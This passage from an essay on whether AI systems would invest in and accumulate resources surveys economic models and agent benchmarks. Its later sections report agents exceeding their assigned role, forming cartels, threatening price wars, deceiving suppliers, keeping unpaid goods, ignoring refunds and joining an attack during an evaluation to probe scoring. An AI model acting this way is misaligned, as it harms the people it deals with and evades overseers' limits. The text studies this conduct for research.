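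METR then had six AI models try to improve on one of the latest records. The best models did better than people would have with the same money, but only for the first $3,000 or less, after which they fell behind. Two older models found no improvement that retesting confirmed. Most of the money went on experiments, and METR thinks a better setup would have used fewer.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI doing research to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may be faster than a person at first, but a second pass round the tree yields very little. The returns to research therefore depend on the researcher's ability as well as on what remains to be discovered. A more capable agent could get good returns from a project that a weaker one had abandoned.

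### The limits of self-modification

Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that there is a limit to how much an AI could gain by modifying itself. He starts from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Growth is exponential if effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, but Benthall points out that resistance could rise too.

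Suppose the effort is half the AI's intelligence, and the resistance is 1 plus a hundredth of its intelligence. At an intelligence of 1, the AI improves by almost 50 per cent a year. At 100 it improves by 25 per cent, and at 10,000 by less than half a per cent, because it can never gain more than 50 points in a year.

Benthall then considers prediction, which most other skills require. An AI can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and run as fast as its hardware allows. It can't intelligently improve its starting assumptions without learning from data, and it has to get new data from the world. He concludes that an AI can't produce an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own code.

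AI developers have since made large improvements without reaching these limits. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. AI systems also produce some of their own training data in mathematics and programming by attempting problems and learning from whether the attempts succeed. Benthall's point about data is stronger in fields such as biology, where an AI may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

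When Benthall introduced *Don't Fear the Reaper* on LessWrong, he wrote that his argument might be dated. One commenter there objected to calling the paper a refutation of Bostrom in its subtitle, because the paper says its argument isn't decisive.

Even if Benthall is right, an AI that had run out of ways to improve its code wouldn't necessarily invest less. He says it would need faster hardware and better data, which it would have to get from outside. Low returns to self-modification could therefore give an AI more reason to acquire chips, laboratories and electricity, which people also want.

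### Machines that build machines

Copying a machine requires no new ideas. A second furnace melts as much scrap as the first, so b is close to 1 as long as there are enough workers, materials and energy to run both. At present there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives this as the reason people now consume about four fifths of what they produce.

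Binder uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. His data are US government tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and he adds the robots and chips that would replace workers. He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people instead of new machines, output would double every 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result.

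Binder's estimate implies somewhat faster growth than the paperclip factory example with g = 0.5, in which capacity doubled about every 17 months. If its machines doubled yearly, an AI with a fixed deadline and no discounting would keep building until about a year and a half before the deadline.

Binder also considers what would reduce the returns. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive minerals would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If people also chose not to burn coal and gas, doubling would take closer to two years. And if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Growth would start more slowly, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double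 the first time.

*The industrial explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Before that, AI directing human workers might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The agreement on one year lends the figure some support, but both estimates assume that AI can already do all the cognitive work, and Binder says that current systems aren't close to this. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared an interview with him (Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

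Research and production can also reinforce each other. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 65 per cent for better chip technology alone, and 80 per cent for making more chips alone. These figures are judgements, but they rise as the investment becomes more physical. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the effects in a simple simulation, where fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years.

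### When the AI chooses the investments

These figures all come from economies and laboratories where people decide what to build. The production estimates should apply fairly well to an AI that made those decisions itself, because a solar panel needs the same amount of silicon whoever orders it. But Binder's rate is for a whole economy that reinvests its output in machines. A single AI would have to buy its machines from others, and Binder expects that a rush to build robots would at first raise the prices of machinery and construction.

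The research estimates apply less well to an AI working only for itself. When a company's AI agents have found all the improvements they can, its human researchers can take over, but an AI on its own would have to hire people, become more capable or stop. Judging by the speedrun, the AI models of mid-2026 would stop early. METR expects the returns to spending on agents to eventually stop falling faster than the returns to spending on people, which would remove this limit.

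An AI might also be good at research other than the kind it needs, which in Gans's model is research into technology that extracts resources. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output in the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones. The AI could become vastly better at training AI systems and only slightly better at turning scrap into clips. Its research return might then be above 1 while b for scrap stayed at 0.5.

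An AI could have reason to invest more than a company would with the same technology. Companies capture only part of the value of what they develop, and the rest goes to customers and competitors. An AI that kept all the benefits for its own goal would keep investing past the point where a company would stop.

Opposition, by contrast, would lower an AI's return on investment by getting projects cancelled, much as losses from conflict lowered returns in the jungle economy. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. An AI that was openly building for its own purposes would presumably meet more resistance than a company does.

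## What current AI agents do when they can invest

In most tests where an AI agent can invest, someone has told it to grow, so an agent that builds a large factory is following instructions. These tests show how well the agent invests, but not whether it would expand to serve a goal unrelated to growth. To learn that, we need cases where an agent expanded without being asked because expansion helped with its task. Whether an agent takes resources without permission is a separate question, because an agent that invests poorly can still keep goods it hasn't paid for.

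### A year with one vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, an AI agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and tries to make as much money as it can in one simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and handles refund requests. Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, counts only the bank balance at the end. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in its summary *Vending-Bench 2* that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

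OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results for three newer models. Each figure is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
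| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The average for Opus 5 has a margin of about $2,100 either way, so the order in the middle of the table may be due to chance. The gap between all the models and the human figure is much too large to be due to chance, although the human figure is Andon Labs' own estimate, not the result of a person playing the year.

The scores don't show that the agents invest too little. An income of $63,000 a year is about $170 a day, so a well-run machine would earn back its starting capital in three days. After that, money for stock is no longer scarce, and the result depends on prices, suppliers and keeping the machine full. You also can't tell from a final balance whether an agent bought too little stock in January or too much in December. Since only money in the bank counts, the best plan is to run down the stock before the last day,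 much as the factory AI stopped building before its deadline.

The original test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), found that agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs, even though each task in running the machine was very simple. Backlund and Petersson designed the test to measure whether an agent can stay coherent for a long time. They noted that it also involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities they considered both useful and potentially dangerous. Anthropic, which had its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025, similarly called such a business a good preliminary test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources".

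However, a single machine leaves little room for expansion. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer business tests, most of which give the agent one online store, one supermarket or one machine. An agent that would buy a hundred machines if it could may therefore score the same as an agent that would be satisfied with one. *AutoVend* itself has agents run several sites and examines how their performance changes with the size of the operation, which is closer to the choice that Gans's AI faces.

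### Building a factory or an empire

Computer games about growth give agents more room to invest. In Factorio, players mine ore and use it to build machines, which they can connect into an automated factory. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, asked language models to build the largest factory they could. The models discovered some ways to grow faster, such as drilling with electric power, but failed at more complex automation, such as making electronic circuits. In 24 smaller tasks with fixed resources, they showed promising short-term skills but had trouble analysing their own errors. The models invested when told to grow, but their lack of skill limited how far they got. They date from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can build.

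In the Civilization games, each player founds cities, researches technologies and competes with rivals for hundreds of turns. A new city uses resources that could have gone into something more immediate, and returns them slowly. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, play 23 full games of Civilization VI against the game's built-in opponents. The models won three of the games.

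All the agents received written advice that favoured investment. The advice was to have two cities by turn 40 and four or five by turn 100, and usually to spend gold above 500 if they had no plan for it. The agents also had to write down their plans for the next five to ten turns.

Three of the models produced enough of these plans for Andrews and colleagues to analyse. These models carried out between 48 and 66 per cent of their plans within ten turns, counting a partly completed plan as half. The plans they left undone included "Found second city" and "Build campuses in new cities" (a campus is a district that produces science). Allowing twenty turns raised the overall figure only from 58 to 63 per cent, so most of the missing actions were not just late. The models may have had good reasons to abandon some plans, but the measure can't distinguish this from forgetting.

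The agents also lost track of their rivals. The advice was to check every twenty turns how close each player was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75. In eight of their twenty defeats, they never checked during the last twenty turns, when a check would have shown a rival approaching victory. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that checking would have saved these games. They describe the study as a pilot, and it had no simple scripted player using the same controls for comparison. Still, an agent that writes down an investment and then doesn't make it differs from both an optimiser that expands and one that calculates it should stop.

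### Why slow investments get neglected

In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five existing ways of organising a language model's planning in Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization. Each method used the same language model and played ten games of up to 150 turns. The agents ended with few buildings, averaging from two to seven or eight depending on the method.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to planning everything at once. All areas of the game draw on the same production, so an agent with a single plan for all of them responds to an approaching army and delays building granaries and marketplaces. Their own system makes a separate plan for each area and sets new goals every six turns. It finished with 16 buildings and a score of 61. The other methods scored 35 to 48, though the system's lead in score over the best two could be due to chance.

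Without its regular goals, this system had about as many cities and at least as much military strength, but only 6 buildings instead of 16 and 6 technologies instead of 13. With no goals to return to, the agent abandoned lines of research and switched production before finishing buildings. The same language model can therefore invest reasonably or poorly, depending on the software around it.

The evidence that the other agents spent too much on their armies is weaker, because Jin and colleagues' system had the highest average military strength of all. The others seem to have produced less of nearly everything. The system's instructions also contained strategic advice from human experts, so its success isn't due to the model alone.

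Agents may also neglect slow investments because they don't recognise their value. A player who has just paid for a new city may look worse off than one who spent nothing. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, call a pair of positions a *scoreboard trap* when the one with the higher current score leads to the worse result. To find traps in Freeciv, they saved positions, had the game's built-in players continue from each one several times, and averaged the final scores. About 26 per cent of pairs were traps. The share was 55 per cent in the first tenth of the game and 8 per cent in the last tenth, as one would expect if many early investments take time to pay off. Not every trap involves an investment, though, since the player with the higher score might be about to lose a war.

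Liu and colleagues then showed language models pairs of positions and asked which would turn out better. On traps, where the position with the higher score led to the worse result, five leading models were right only 26 to 34 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right about 80 per cent of the time on pairs where the higher score led to the better result. Telling the models that visible scores could mislead hardly helped.

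If traps make up 26 per cent of the pairs, even the best of these results is about 70 per cent correct overall, while always choosing the higher current score would be right 74 per cent of the time. The models' knowledge of strategy therefore seems to have added nothing to the current scores.

Yet the descriptions contained enough information to do better. Liu and colleagues corrected the bias in a much smaller model by training it on how positions eventually turned out, and it judged 78 per cent of new traps correctly. A similar model trained on the judgements of GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, picked up most of its bias and judged only 39 per cent correctly.

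Better judgement of positions improved play only slightly. Liu and colleagues also trained a small language model to play 120-turn games. The version trained using the judge's predictions did best, with an average final score of 23.4, but versions trained only on the final score or on the running score reached 23.2 and 23.3. The same model with prompting alone reached 13.2 at best. An agent that learns by playing may therefore learn to invest without first becoming good at explaining which position is stronger.

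These results don't show when an agent would stop investing. Freeciv's score counts citizens, technologies and wonders, so a player gets credit for capacity without having to turn it into anything else. By that measure, an AI that built factories forever and made no clips would look successful. Civilization VI is closer to the factory model, because one way to win is to develop technology for most of the game and then spend production on space projects. All three wins that Andrews and colleagues recorded were of this kind, but three are too few to show how well the agents timed the switch to space projects.

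### Money now or more money later

In the factory model, an AI with a discount rate above its growth rate never invests. Researchers have tried to measure how language models discount by offering them choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They often use the formula

value today = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where a higher k means more impatience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. With the delay in days, people had a k of about 0.013. The models' values were three to eight times lower, which makes them considerably more patient.

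To see whether that is patient enough to invest, we can calculate how much each would want later instead of $100 today. The last row gives the value of $100 of factory capacity that grows at g = 0.5 a year.

| | After 1 year | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| People (k = 0.013) | $575 | $2,000 |
| Model with one third of that k | $258 | $733 |
| Model with one eighth of that k | $159 | $337 |
| Factory capacity | $165 | $739 |

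The most patient model would just barely invest for one year. The least patient model wouldn't, but it would invest if it could leave the money in the factory for four years. A person with these preferences would need about seven. Longer periods make the investment worthwhile because the formula makes the required amount rise linearly with time, while the factory grows exponentially. Under a constant discount rate, an investment that wasn't worth making for one year wouldn't become worth making over a longer period.

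This calculation extrapolates far beyond the questionnaire, and the measurements aren't stable. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered made a smaller one more impatient and a larger one more patient. Contrary to Rios-Sialer and colleagues' main result, an earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), found that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. It used older models and different sums and delays, so we can't tell whether the results differ mainly because of the models or the questions.

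Many models may not have a single discount rate. A larger reward for waiting should make a decision-maker more willing to wait, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models' choices didn't follow the expected pattern, even those of several models that reason before answering. This would make it hard to choose a measured discount rate for the factory model.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models account for a deadline. They asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years for someone who needed the result within one to five years, so only the first option would pay in time. Qwen3-4B, the small open model they studied in most detail, chose the ten-year option about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4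 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using an either-or rule that failed at longer horizons.

The strongest models understand that an investment is worthless if it pays off after the deadline, which is the main thing an agent must know to stop building in time. Understanding this doesn't show they would apply it over thousands of steps. The models in the Civilization games also knew they should watch their rivals.

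Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's preference directly by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. This roughly tripled the odds that the model would pick a long-term answer over a short-term one, and they could also shift it toward short-term answers. Stronger adjustments made its writing worse. A designer who wanted to use this method to keep an AI from expanding might have to make it extremely impatient, because only extreme impatience kept the factory AI from building.

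A more basic problem with using these questionnaires as evidence about investment is that their questions are about money in imaginary situations, whereas an agent at work usually gets its time horizon from its task. The Vending-Bench agents were told to maximise their balance at the end of the year. An agent that follows this instruction should wait for the larger sum whenever it arrives before the year ends, regardless of how it would answer a question about $100 today.

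### Expanding without being told to

Some Vending-Bench agents went beyond the business they had been given. Inc. Russia, citing Andon Labs' results, reported that Claude Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale to its competitors and planned to install a second vending machine, although the rules assigned it only one. Nobody had suggested either step, but both served its assigned task of making money.

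This looks like the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but it supports only part of their argument, which covers agents with nearly any final goal. The Vending-Bench agents had an open-ended goal that was close to an instruction to acquire resources, and a second machine is an obvious way to make more money. The episode suggests that a capable agent can think of expanding without being told to, and may pay little attention to limits on its role. It doesn't show that an agent with a modest goal would do the same. It would be much more informative if an agent told to earn $1,000 had planned a second machine after earning it.

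Agents have also planned to control their rivals. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test, several agents can run machines side by side. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It wrote of "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Opus 5 offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused.

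These are investments in power more than in productive capacity. A dependent competitor doesn't help an agent sell more drinks from the same machine, but it gives the agent some influence over how the competitor uses its own machine. Fable 5 and Opus 5 could seek power through ordinary emails, without building the dangerous specialist that Gans thought an AI would need. That makes them closer to his integrated AI than to the AI in his main argument.

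It is unclear how common this is. Andon Labs describes Fable 5's plan as one instance, and the report on Opus 5 doesn't give the number of runs for the second machine. The figures for price-fixing are better. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena runs, and Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. But a cartel gets more money from customers, so it is only indirect evidence about investment.

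The tendency also varies between models from the same company. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model formed cartels less often than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It also earned less, but this doesn't establish a trade-off between good conduct and profit, because Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still made less than Opus 5. If a goal and enough intelligence were sufficient for power-seeking, we wouldn't expect it to disappear in one version and return in another. Training evidently makes a large difference, as we would expect if Thorstad's view is right.

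### Taking without permission

The September 2026 runs include some clear cases of taking. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding accidental duplicate shipments from the suppliers who sent them. Opus 5.5 used made-up price histories to bargain and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. Opus 5 had earlier ignored customers who were entitled to refunds.

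Gans expected an AI without power to rely on voluntary trade, but an agent can keep a second shipment sent by mistake without investing anything if the supplier hasn't noticed. Such a supplier is like the weakest people in his model, whom the AI could overpower without using any resources. The amounts taken were small, but they suggest that an agent may stay within voluntary trade only where the other party is paying attention.

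These cases aren't evidence that an agent would go on to build up the ability to take more, as the AI in Gans's model does. No agent used what it had taken to overpower anyone stronger, and one year with one vending machine would give an agent little reason to try.

The suppliers were simulated, and the models had that information. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models can. The company's researchers acknowledge that the tests provide individual observations more than a sound basis for comparing the reliability of different models.

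Enforcement was also weaker than in most real businesses. In the Arena games with Opus 5, management accepted agents' complaints but never intervened. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price agreement and then complained that a rival had undercut the agreed price. Fines or the loss of a supplier would have made such conduct less profitable, so agents that cared only about their balance should have done less of it. They might do more of it if they had years to benefit from what they took.

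Outside simulations, OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR found in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how they were being scored. An agent with that goal could do a great deal of damage, but it would have no reason to keep accumulating resources once it understood the scoring.
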